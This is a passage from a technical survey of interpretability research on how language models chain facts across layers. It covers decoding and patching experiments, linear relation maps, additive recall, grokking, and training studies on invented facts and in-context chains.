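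Training models on the task made their use of depth clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on stories with up to ten relations. When they updated all the parameters, the correct answer emerged in later layers for longer chains, as expected if the models reason in stages. These models did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, perhaps because they had already used their full depth. When the researchers made only small updates to the attention layers, the models did just as well on the longer stories. In these models, the logit lens showed the answer emerging at similar depths for short and long chains, but patching showed that information about longer chains took more layers to combine.

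### Readable stages that the answer does not use

Decoding can also suggest a staged route that a network does not take. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrated this in small transformers trained on an arithmetic task. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the network has to report the corresponding digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

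For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. The obvious way to evaluate the formula is to compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of $N$ and $B$ not seen in training.

Linear readouts were consistent with the sequence. At the token for $D$, the value of $B^D$ was most readable at layer 0 and the quotient $N/B^D$ at layer 2. The final answer was most readable at layer 9 of the output positions. All of these readouts had an $R^2$ of at least 0.94. But the intermediate quantities were also substantially readable in the networks before any training, so their presence alone did not show that the networks had learned to compute them.

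Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the token for $D$. They replaced only the information that attention reads from that token with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the output positions read the quotient there, using a prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should change the answer, but the networks gave the original answer every time. With a prompt that differed only in $D$, they gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So although the token's state contained a quotient, the output positions read only the digit position from it. A further search found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly reach the output separately and combine there.

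These are small networks trained on a single task, and how they combine the three numbers at the output is still unknown, so they could compute in stages there. The result still matters for the two-hop studies, because finding John Lennon at the token "Imagine" before Yoko Ono at the final token is the same kind of evidence as finding the quotient before the answer. The final token might read only the song from that position and combine it with both relations later.

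Researchers could run a similar test on the Dallas question using a second prompt that asks for the capital of the *country* containing Dallas, so that the bridge entity is the United States instead of Texas. They would replace only the information that attention carries from "Dallas" to the final token with the corresponding information from the second prompt. The answer should change from Austin to Washington, D.C. if that information includes the bridge entity, and stay the same if it includes only the city.

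## Experiments on whether a relation acts as a reusable function

According to the staged-operator account, a single mechanism for "has the capital" turns Texas into Austin and would turn any other state into its capital. Inserting California into Haiku's Dallas prompt produced "Sacramento", as this account predicts. But in the attribution graph, "Texas" and "say a capital" separately raise "say Austin", and a model could reach the same answers without applying a function.

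### Three readings of the step from Texas to Austin

The graph is compatible with at least three mechanisms:

- Function: the model has components for "has the capital" that take a representation of a place and return its capital. The same components handle Texas, California and China.
- Overlap: this is the adding-up account described earlier. "Texas" promotes Texan words, "capital" promotes capitals, and Austin is in both sets. Neither contribution depends on the other.
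- Stored entry: one unit responds to the combination of Texas and "capital" and promotes Austin. California has a separate unit, as does every other state whose capital the model knows.

All three predict the California result, but two other interventions could tell them apart.

One experiment is to remove "say a capital" with "Texas" present and again with "Texas" removed, and compare how much the score of "Austin" changes. Under the overlap reading, the two changes are equal. Under the other two readings, removing "say a capital" should change the score much more when "Texas" is present.

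The other intervention is to remove the component that joins Texas and "capital", then ask the model for the capitals of other states. The model should still answer "Sacramento" for California if the component is a stored entry for Texas, but should fail if the component is part of a general function. A shared component isn't enough to show that the relation is a reusable function. In Llama, weakening a single neuron changed the answer for most states, but that neuron may only promote capitals in general.

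### A threshold in the toy graph

The invented graph from earlier shows how the first test works. "Say Austin" receives 0.6 from "Texas", 0.4 from "say a capital" and 0.2 directly from "Dallas", for a total of 1.2. Suppose this feature stays at zero unless its input exceeds 0.9.

| Inputs removed | Input left | Activity without a threshold | Activity with a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
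| "Dallas", direct edge only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Texas" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Texas" and "say a capital" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Without a threshold, removing "say a capital" lowers the feature's activation by 0.4 whether "Texas" is present (1.2 to 0.8) or absent (0.6 to 0.2), because the inputs simply add. With the threshold, the same removal lowers it by 1.2 when "Texas" is present and has no effect when it is absent, so the feature activates only when both inputs are present.

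The edges of the attribution graph are identical in both versions because they describe the feature's input before the threshold is applied. The threshold has no visible effect in the undisturbed run because the input exceeds it.

Very strong interventions would also fail to show the difference. Setting "Texas" to −2 times its value leaves an input of −0.6, which silences the feature with or without the threshold. Weakening "Texas" gradually would be more informative. Activity would decline steadily to 0.6 without a threshold, but with one it would fall to about 0.9 and then drop to zero once "Texas" was at half strength.

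A threshold rules out plain addition but not a table of stored entries, since each state's capital could have its own feature with its own threshold. Researchers need evidence from many entities to tell such a table from a general function.

### Relations that a linear map can reproduce

If "has the capital" is a function, researchers should be able to estimate it from a few countries and apply it to others. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tests this for 47 relations with a very simple function, a linear map plus a constant. Its main results are for GPT-J.

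Let $s$ be the state at the last token of the subject, such as "Germany", at some intermediate layer. Let $o$ be the last-layer state from which the model predicts the answer. For a relation $r$, the map is

$$o \approx \beta\, W_r\, s + b_r$$

The researchers derived $W_r$ from the model's own computation instead of training it. For eight example subjects, they calculated how small changes in $s$ would change $o$, and averaged the resulting matrices. The constant $b_r$ is the average of what remains of $o$ after subtracting each example's matrix times its $s$. The averaged matrix tends to underestimate how much $o$ changes, so the factor $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, scales it up.

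They tested the maps in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map predicts the same first token of the answer as the full model. Causality is how often researchers can run the map backwards to change the answer. For example, to make the model continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet", they computed the necessary change in $s$,

$$\Delta s = W_r^{\dagger}\,(o' - o)$$

where $o'$ is the final state for a guitarist and $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W_r$. They then added this change to the state for Miles Davis and let the model continue.

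| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| City to country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
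| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Almost half of the 47 relations had a faithfulness above 0.6. The wording of the prompt made little difference, as scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.87 across four ways of asking for a capital. GPT-J could correctly name the chief executives of 69 companies, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores for relations like this one. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves such facts by a more complicated, non-linear process.

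In a question about the capital of a landmark's country, the second hop is therefore much closer to linear than the first. But the study did not test multi-hop questions. Its maps start from an entity named in the prompt, whereas a bridge entity forms deeper in the network. This difference matters because the map for "plays the sport of" worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly.

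### What the linear map leaves open

The success for capitals looks like strong support for a function, but the overlap reading can produce a linear map as well. Leaving out $\beta$ and the final normalisation, the map gives each word $w$ the score

$$\text{score}(w) = u_w^{\top} W_r\, s + u_w^{\top} b_r$$

where $u_w$ is the vector that the model uses to score that word. The second term is the same for every subject, so for "capital" it can raise capitals in general. If all relations shared one matrix $W$, the first term would depend only on the subject and the second only on the relation. This would be exactly the overlap reading. The function reading requires the matrix itself to change with the relation.

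Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, offer evidence on how much a shared matrix could explain. They estimated one map for each type of entity, such as countries or people, in the open model OLMo-3-7B, using the prompt "{} is known for", which names no relation. The map for countries, applied to Germany, shows which words the model associates with Germany when the prompt doesn't mention its capital.

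They then checked how highly this readout ranked the model's answers for 28 relations. The higher a relation's answers typically ranked, the more faithful its own linear map tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of entity. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that whether a relation can be decoded linearly depends largely on what the subject's representation already contains. If "Berlin" is already prominent among the words associated with Germany, the relation may only need to favour capitals.

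This doesn't establish that a shared matrix is enough. The correct capital was among the readout's top five words for 42% of countries, while the map fitted to capitals matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the overlap reading only requires Berlin to outrank other capitals, not every other word. A fairer test would add the constant for "capital" to the shared readout and count how often the correct capital came first.

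A successful map also doesn't show that the model avoids stored entries. The lower layers may already have looked up Berlin and added it to the state for Germany, so that the map only has to read it out. In that case, eight examples could be enough to fit the map even if every country has an unrelated entry, because the map itself wouldn't have to contain those entries. The maps in GPT-J performed much worse on the subject's initial embedding, before the lower layers had added anything.

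Faithfulness depends only on the first token, so it can also be high for a trivial reason. When Rohweder and colleagues asked a model which university each of 91 people attended, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them. A map that always predicted this word would be faithful more than half the time without identifying any university.

### Additive recall

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda's study of one-hop recall provides the most direct evidence for overlap. They examined the components of Pythia-2.8b, an open model, on prompts such as "Germany has capital city". For each attention head, they measured how much it directly raised the score of each possible answer, and how much of that increase came from the subject and how much from the relation.

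Some heads, called subject heads, draw at least ten times as much of their support for the correct answer from the subject as from the relation. These heads extract their usual kind of attribute even when the prompt asks for something else. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads have the opposite ratio. For "has capital city", they promote many cities, in nearly the same proportions whatever the country. Patching the main relation heads did not reduce the model's performance on average, which suggests that these heads do not depend on the subject even indirectly. MLP layers also promote many possible answers to the relation.

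In the study's example, Germany is associated with words such as "German", "Rhine" and "BMW", and the relation "has capital city" is associated with "London", "Rome" and "Canberra". Berlin belongs to both sets, much as Austin does in the Dallas graph.

Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads, which draw on both the subject and the relation, so the separation isn't complete. When these heads read from the relation's words, they often favour the correct answer over other capitals, because information about the subject has already reached those words. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, which would make them more like a function.

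Additive contributions don't rule out a function, because a function's result would also appear in the residual stream as one term in a sum. The evidence for overlap is that the relation heads promote the same cities for different countries. This doesn't explain how a subject head obtained "Berlin" from Germany, which could still involve a stored entry.

### Heads that resolve the bridge

The additive recall experiments involve one hop from a named subject. Testing whether a model can pass an unstated bridge entity to different relations requires changing the second relation while keeping the bridge. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) did this in Gemma-2-27B with puzzles made only of examples. "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," should continue with "Ottawa", because Oshawa is in Canada. The model has to infer both relations from the pattern.

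Each puzzle named a city, university or landmark in one of more than 40 countries and asked for that country's capital or calling code. The researchers ran one prompt that asked for a calling code and ended with a Canadian city, and another that asked for a capital and ended with "Florence". They then copied the output of one pair of attention heads at the final token from the calling-code run into the capital run. The model's answer should shift from "Rome" towards Canada's calling code if the heads carried a finished answer, or to "Ottawa" if they carried the country.

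A pair of heads in layer 24 had the second effect. In one set of tests, the researchers copied the pair's output from prompts about universities and calling codes into prompts about cities and capitals. The capital of the inserted country rose to the model's top ten predictions at least 73% of the time, and to first place more than 40% of the time. Without the intervention, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Transfers also worked in the other direction, from capitals to calling codes. Some of these transfers worked better when the researchers multiplied the copied output, usually by about 2.

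This is better evidence for the third prediction than the California swap, whose source prompt also asked for a capital. The model is unlikely to compute the capital when the prompt asks about calling codes. The result also counts against a single stored link from each city to its capital, because the copied representation works with a relation that the source prompt didn't use.

It doesn't fully rule out overlap, since a representation of Canada might itself promote "Ottawa" along with other Canadian words. The transfers to calling codes are harder to explain this way, because a representation of Japan would have to promote "81" as well as "Tokyo", which is closely associated with Japan in ordinary text.

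Another set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, distinguishes puzzles about capitals from puzzles about calling codes. When the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples as a control, so that cities no longer matched their capitals, these heads' outputs remained similar to those on the real puzzles. This fits overlap better than a function, because the shuffled puzzles have no consistent function to apply, only a category of answer to promote. But the similarity doesn't show what the outputs do later in the network. The MLP layers after layer 24 had weaker causal effects at the final token than the attention heads, so the study doesn't establish exactly where the model maps Canada to Ottawa.

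The model's use of the bridge depended on how many examples it had. With 20 examples, patching the two heads had the strong effects described above. With only two, patching often left the new country's capital around rank 1,000, although the heads already distinguished countries to some extent. The smaller Gemma-2-2B had a weaker and noisier version of the mechanism. The mechanism also appeared in Gemma-2-27B on puzzles that linked products, founders and headquarters through an unstated company. Accuracy on those puzzles was lower.

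### When models skip the intermediate value

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, compared tasks in which a model appears to compute a bridge with tasks in which it doesn't. They write a two-step task as $g(f(x))$. In one task, $f$ turns a word into its antonym and $g$ translates the antonym into Spanish. In another, $f$ maps a film to its director and $g$ maps the director to their birth year. Each prompt contained ten examples but didn't name either step, to avoid encouraging the model to work in two steps.

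The researchers applied the logit lens to their main model, Llama 3 3B, on questions that it answered correctly both as a whole and one step at a time. When the task was to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym (for "bogus", the antonym is "authentic" and the answer is "auténtico"), the English antonym clearly appeared before the Spanish word. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, no signal for the director appeared before the year.

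Most examples clearly fit one method or the other. The researchers scored the intermediate value by its highest reciprocal rank at any layer, which is 1 for the top-ranked word, 0.5 for the second and so on. In 82% of the examples, this score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The model therefore seems mainly to use different methods for different questions and tasks, rather than weakly computing the intermediate value every time. Which method the model used was only weakly related to its accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$).

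To explain the difference, Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a task amounts to a constant shift between the model's input and output vectors:

$$\text{output vector of } g(f(x)) \approx \text{input vector of } x + t$$

The vector $t$ is the same for every $x$ in the task. The better this formula fitted a task, the weaker the signal for the intermediate value tended to be ($r^2 = 0.65$, and 0.66 on average in the other models they tested). The relationship was weaker ($r^2 = 0.30$) when they used a version of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. They suggest that training makes some compound relations simple enough for the model to apply in one step, and that the model computes the others by composing their parts.

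The limits of the logit lens may explain part of the contrast. The researchers searched only for the first token, which is often the whole antonym but only part of a director's name. Birth years are also similar to one another, so a constant shift could fit well whether or not the model skips the director.

They partly addressed this with a patching test, copying one internal state from a prompt about antonyms in German into a prompt about antonyms in Spanish. On their measure of the model's predictions, the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95. The Spanish translation of the inserted antonym rose by 0.20, as expected if Spanish translation acts as a function on the new word. But the antonym's German translation rose by 0.24, so the copied state also carried either the finished German answer or the instruction to translate into German. The effects differed between examples with and without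 a readable intermediate value, which suggests that the logit lens detects a real difference in processing.

Even when a model can do both steps, it often fails to combine them. When Llama 3 3B got each step right separately, it still failed on 20% to 100% of the full questions, depending on the task. Across four representative tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter model, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. If these models have second-step functions, the functions don't reliably work on the output of the first step.

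### Composite tasks in successive layers

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, tested reuse from the side of the relation. They used 15 two-step tasks, such as giving a country's capital in lowercase, in four models with three to eight billion parameters. They ran the models on many composite prompts, each with five examples, and averaged the state at the final token. They then inserted this average into prompts for just one of the two steps, with no examples, and measured how much it helped:

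$$\text{strength} = \frac{A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{examples}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{none}}$ is the model's accuracy without examples, $A_{\text{examples}}$ is its accuracy with five examples, and $A_{\text{patched}}$ is its accuracy with the inserted state. A strength of 1 means the inserted state helps as much as the examples do. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

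| First step | Second step | Strength for the first step | Strength for the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Lowercase | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Choose the last country in a list | Country to capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Antonym | English to Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Choose the last item in a list | First letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The average over six representative tasks was 0.66. The model's representation of "give the capital" transferred well whether finding the capital was the first step or the second. This suggests that a relation doesn't need a separate representation for each place in the chain. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the best layer for each case.

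Two further experiments examined the order in which the models carry out the steps. When the researchers blocked attention to the examples from an early layer onwards, the models often gave the result of only one step, such as "slow" as the antonym of "fast". When they blocked it only from a later layer onwards, the models could complete both steps and give the capitalised answer "Slow". In the logit lens readings, the intermediate answer was strongest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later.

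These results fit a staged process, but the inserted state mainly specifies which task the model should do. The results don't show how the model then gets from France to Paris, and any of the three mechanisms could explain that step. The researchers also chose pairs of clearly different steps, such as recalling a fact and changing its case. They expect similar steps to be harder to separate, and two factual relations in a row would be more similar than most of their pairs.

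### Which relations fit which reading

Facts about capitals, fathers and chief executives are arbitrary, so a model must store them somewhere whether or not a relation acts as a reusable function. The interpretations differ on where the model stores the facts and how the relation retrieves them. For countries and capitals, the experiments fit a combination in which the lower layers add a country's stored associations to its representation and a shared mechanism then selects the capital. In Pythia, much of this selection is overlap. In Gemma-2-27B, when the prompt doesn't name the country, the transfers between capitals and calling codes suggest something closer to a function.

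Overlap works best when a relation has a distinctive set of answers, as "capital" and "plays the sport of" do. It can't work alone when two relations share the same set of possible answers, as birth year and death year do. If a person's name promotes both of their years and the relation only promotes years in general, overlap can't distinguish between the two. To answer both questions reliably, the model needs a mechanism that treats the same person differently depending on the relation.

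The idea that a model stores each answer separately is most plausible for a person's parents and a company's chief executive, because linear maps fail on these relations and almost every subject has its own answer. The failure of a linear map is only indirect evidence, since the model could apply a non-linear function. Haiku's lookup-table features for addition look more directly like stored entries, although a transcoder can also produce such features when the underlying mechanism is smoother.

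When translating a word's antonym, Llama 3 3B usually computes the intermediate word and seems to use it. When giving the birth year of a film's director, it seems to go directly from the film to the year. If so, there is no second hop for a reusable function to perform.

The experiments don't settle which of these readings is correct for the Dallas question. State capitals are a distinctive set of answers, so overlap could in principle be enough to produce the right one. None of the experiments on this question removed "say a capital" both with "Texas" in place and without it.

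## Training experiments and tests with shortcuts removed

To rule out a memorised link such as one from Dallas to Austin, researchers can train a model on invented facts, or search large text collections and keep only questions whose first entity and answer never appear in the same document. Either way, they know at least approximately which facts the model saw together. A correct answer then can't come from text that linked the first entity to the answer, although training can create such a link in other ways.

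### A staged circuit that forms late in training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts, with each of 2,000 entities as the subject of 20 facts. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus a random sample of two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% never appeared in a two-hop question in training.

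After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training examples correctly but at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions built from the 95%. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100%. Improvement long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. On two-hop questions built from the other 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

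Each question consisted of three tokens, one for the first entity and one for each of the two relations. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and interventions and found that the trained network answers in two stages. By layer 5, the state at the first relation's token encodes the bridge entity, while the state at the second relation's token still encodes the second relation. The layers above combine the two into the answer.

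Before grokking, the bridge entity could already be decoded at layer 5, but replacing this state had very little effect on the answer. The network had apparently memorised the answer to each training question and did not use the bridge entity it represented. A study that only decoded the bridge entity would have wrongly concluded that the network had already learned the two-step route.

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each method has to store. Let $A$ be the number of single facts and $\varphi$ the number of two-hop training questions per single fact. A network that memorises everything stores $(1+\varphi)A$ items. A staged network stores at most $2A$: the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy in its upper layers, for use as second hops. With $\varphi = 7.2$, as in the experiment above, memorising takes about four times as much storage. Training includes a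 penalty on large weights, which gradually favours the staged network because it stores less.

Two further results fit this explanation. With $\varphi = 18$, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. When the researchers changed the number of entities but kept $\varphi$ the same, generalisation did not speed up relative to fitting the training data. These ratios are very high, though. By a rough count, $\varphi = 7.2$ covers 38% of all the two-hop questions that can be built from the 95%, and $\varphi = 18$ covers 95% of those possible questions.

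Much as in the similar eight-layer network of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the need for a second copy also explains why this network failed on the remaining 5% of facts. It still formed the correct bridge entity and kept the second relation available, but its upper layers had not stored the second facts, because none of these had served as a second hop in training. A variant that shared weights between layers did better on questions about these facts.

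The result therefore supports only part of the staged-operator account. Earlier hops happen in lower layers, as predicted, but the upper layers contain a second table of facts rather than a function that works on any entity.

Wang and colleagues trained similar networks to compare two entities on an attribute such as age. The networks learned to look up both values in parallel in the same lower layers, and they succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. So chaining facts is harder because the network may need the same fact at two different depths, not because it has to combine two facts.

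### Longer chains need much more data

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that wrote *CaKE*, extended this approach to three and four hops in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained the smallest, 12-layer version of GPT-2 on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

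| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with the next smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% (100,000 questions) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% (1,000,000 questions) |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. They tested only three chain lengths, with widely spaced training set sizes, but found the same pattern with a second, smaller set of facts. The amount of data needed increases tenfold with each hop, while the share of possible questions needed in training falls from a half to an eighth.

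To find the cause, they restricted the first two hops of the four-hop questions to one relation each. The network then needed only 20,000 training questions. They conclude that the number of relation combinations, rather than the number of facts in the chain, determines how many training questions the network needs. But the restriction may also have shortened the chain, because when the first two relations never change, the network can learn their combined result as one fact for each starting person.

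Their test of hop order avoids many of the problems with decoding. They paired each question with another that differed in a single bridge entity but passed through the same entities at every other step. They then copied the state at the last token from the second question into the first, one layer at a time.

Suppose the original question asks for the capital of the country where the singer of "Superstition" was born, and a second asks for the capital of the country where the author of the general theory of relativity died. The bridge people are Stevie Wonder and Albert Einstein, but both questions lead to the United States and Washington, D.C. If researchers copy a state that encodes Einstein from the second question into the first, the model should look for the country where Einstein was born, which is Germany, and answer Berlin. If the copied state already encodes the United States, the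 answer should stay the same. The layers at which copying changes the answer therefore show where the model uses the person.

In the four-hop network, changing the first bridge entity had the strongest effect at layer 1 and little effect at deeper layers. Changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered at even deeper layers. These effects are stronger evidence for the predicted order than any of the decoding results, because they measure what the answer depends on. The network did not show the layer-order inversion that Liu and colleagues found in Llama 3.

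Yao and colleagues also prove that depth has to grow with the number of hops in some cases. If the attention patterns do not depend on the starting entity, then for some sets of relations a network needs at least

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

layers, where $k$ is the number of hops, $p$ the number of bits per value, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $H$ the number of attention heads per layer. For a network the size of theirs with 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem shows that the required depth grows in proportion to the chain in the worst case, but it places no practical limit on chains of four hops.

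When the researchers trained the network on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing all the questions from the start helped much less. During gradual training, the circuit for early hops formed first, and later stages built on it. Pretrained and larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, also needed much more data for longer chains.

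### A direct link that no text taught

Using invented facts ensures that a model has not memorised a link from the first entity to the answer, but it does not guarantee that the model goes through the bridge entity. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained transformers only on single facts and then tested them on two-hop questions, which the models failed to answer. The models had learned to produce the bridge entity as an output and to use it as an input, but nothing in training required these two representations to match.

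Adding one trivial task, called an identity bridge, enabled models to answer two-hop questions even though their training contained none. In this task, the model sees a bridge entity and has to repeat it.

Surprisingly, even a network with a single layer could do this. The network simply adds up a row of scores for each token in its input:

$$\text{score}(X) = \sum_{x \in X} W_x$$

where $W_x$ is the row of the matrix $W$ that belongs to token $x$. It has no second layer in which to apply the second relation. The table shows how it can still answer the Dallas question, with invented numbers.

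| Token | Texas | California | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "is in the state of" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "has the capital" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The second relation raises the scores of all capitals equally, so a small score for "Austin" in the row for "Dallas" gives "Austin" the highest total among them. With only "Dallas" and the first relation as input, the totals are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the network correctly answers "Texas".

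The question is how "Dallas" acquired a score for "Austin" when no training example linked the two. Lin and colleagues show that gradient descent in this network favours the solution of

$$\min_W \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|W\|_*^2 \quad \text{such that every correct answer leads by at least 1}$$

The nuclear norm $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when rows share a pattern. The row for "Texas" needs high scores for "Texas", because of the repetition task, and for "Austin", because of the second fact. The row for "Dallas" needs a high score for "Texas". Reusing the pattern from the "Texas" row provides this score with the smallest nuclear norm, and also gives the "Dallas" row some of the score for "Austin". Without the repetition task, the two rows have no high score in common, so the "Dallas" row doesn't pick up any score for "Austin". For the simplest set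 of facts, Lin and colleagues prove that the network succeeds with the repetition task and fails without it.

This mechanism is purely additive, and it counts here as a shortcut because the network never represents Texas as an intermediate step to Austin. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin in Haiku's graph could have arisen this way, even if no text had linked the two cities.

A direct link works poorly when the first entity has several possible answers, because it doesn't identify the one the question asks for. Accuracy did fall as the researchers increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, both in the one-layer network and in the deeper ones (GPT-2 and 12-layer networks modelled on Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma). This similarity is the main evidence that the deeper networks also use direct links. With smaller initial weights or a stronger penalty on large weights, GPT-2 did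 much better, and its state after the first hop became more like its state for the bridge entity. The GPT-2 networks trained this way may have learned something closer to two real steps.

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as the name of a novel followed by "was born in the city of". The probability of the author's birthplace rose most where the models had learned to answer the full question. This is consistent with a direct link from the novel to the city. However, the prompt makes no sense when applied to a novel, so a model might process it as being about the author and still reach the city through that bridge entity.

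### Paths through a graph

Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, applied attribution graphs to small networks with known training data. They trained five-layer transformers to write out the shortest path between two points in a graph, given a prompt listing the graph's connections. In one example, the path runs from point 4 through 5 to 7. The attribution graph shows that the network has merged the connections 4–5 and 5–7 when it is about to write "5". The network has to look ahead to the end point to choose the next step, much as answering a multi-hop question requires going past the first fact.

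The researchers also found that the networks memorized connections from training. Every prompt showed part of one larger graph. In a test with 10 points, the network first learned to find paths in the larger graph from memory, when the prompt listed no connections. It later learned to keep to the connections in the prompt. With 50 points, some of the network's paths used connections that were in the larger graph but not in the prompt.

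The depth of merging varied with the problem. In sparser graphs, the networks identified many of the relevant connections in layers 1 and 2, while in denser graphs they relied more on layer 3. The evidence for merging comes only from attribution graphs, not from interventions. Dai and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, which can reduce several steps to one, so an apparent single merging step could be a short sequence.

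### Chaining facts given in the prompt

The path experiments show that a network can make the same connection using information stored in its weights or given in its prompt. When the prompt contains both facts needed for a multi-hop question, attention can retrieve them from there, so no layer needs to have stored them.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, worked out how a small transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer chains facts of this kind. Every prompt contained five unrelated chains of the form A → B, B → C and ended with the first entity of one chain, and the network had to name the last entity of that chain. The researchers reassigned the symbols for every prompt so that the network could not memorise the answers.

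Over roughly the first 400 training steps, the network learned to guess among the last entities of the five chains, giving each about the same probability. After about 800 steps, it suddenly began to answer almost perfectly. Skipping the MLP layers made almost no difference at either stage, so attention performs nearly all the computation.

Even guessing takes some computation, because the network has to tell last entities from bridge entities. It does this by scoring them. Each entity on the right of an arrow raises its own score and lowers the scores of entities that appeared earlier on the left of an arrow. These two effects cancel for a bridge entity, which appears once on each side, while a last entity appears only on the right and keeps its high score.

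The mature network chains the facts one layer at a time:

1. In layer 1, each entity on the right of an arrow copies the entity on its left, so B now carries a record of A, and C a record of B.
2. In layer 2, the final token, A, attends to the entity that carries a record of A. This is B, and the final token copies it.
3. In layer 3, the final token uses B in the same way to find C.

This is the clearest known example of a network performing hops in order of depth. Each step works for any entity, as a reusable function should, but the network only follows arrows and does not distinguish between relations. Theoretical work had described another method that needs far fewer layers for long chains, because the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops. The network could have learned this method but did not.

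Guo and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B on similar chains in ordinary language, such as one linking a species to its genus and family, using invented names. Adding one distracting chain halved the probability of the correct answer. With more distracting chains, the model gave the correct ending and each wrong ending about the same probability, much like the small network early in training.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each. Afterwards it usually answered correctly even on prompts with four, which it had not seen in training. The researchers interpret this as a switch from guessing to querying in sequence. The behaviour fits that interpretation, but they measured only Llama's output probabilities, so its internal method could differ from the small network's.

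### Fine-tuning on separately taught facts

Researchers can also train pretrained models on invented facts, which lets them study models of realistic size while knowing what training data the models saw about those facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts about 693 fictional couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. The other 243 couples were used for testing.

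All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step. Without written steps, their accuracy on the test couples was no better than chance.

This result would be expected from the experiments by Wang and colleagues, because the facts about the test couples never appeared in a two-hop question in training. The training data also contained only one two-hop question for every two facts about the demonstrated couples, far below the ratios that led to grokking.

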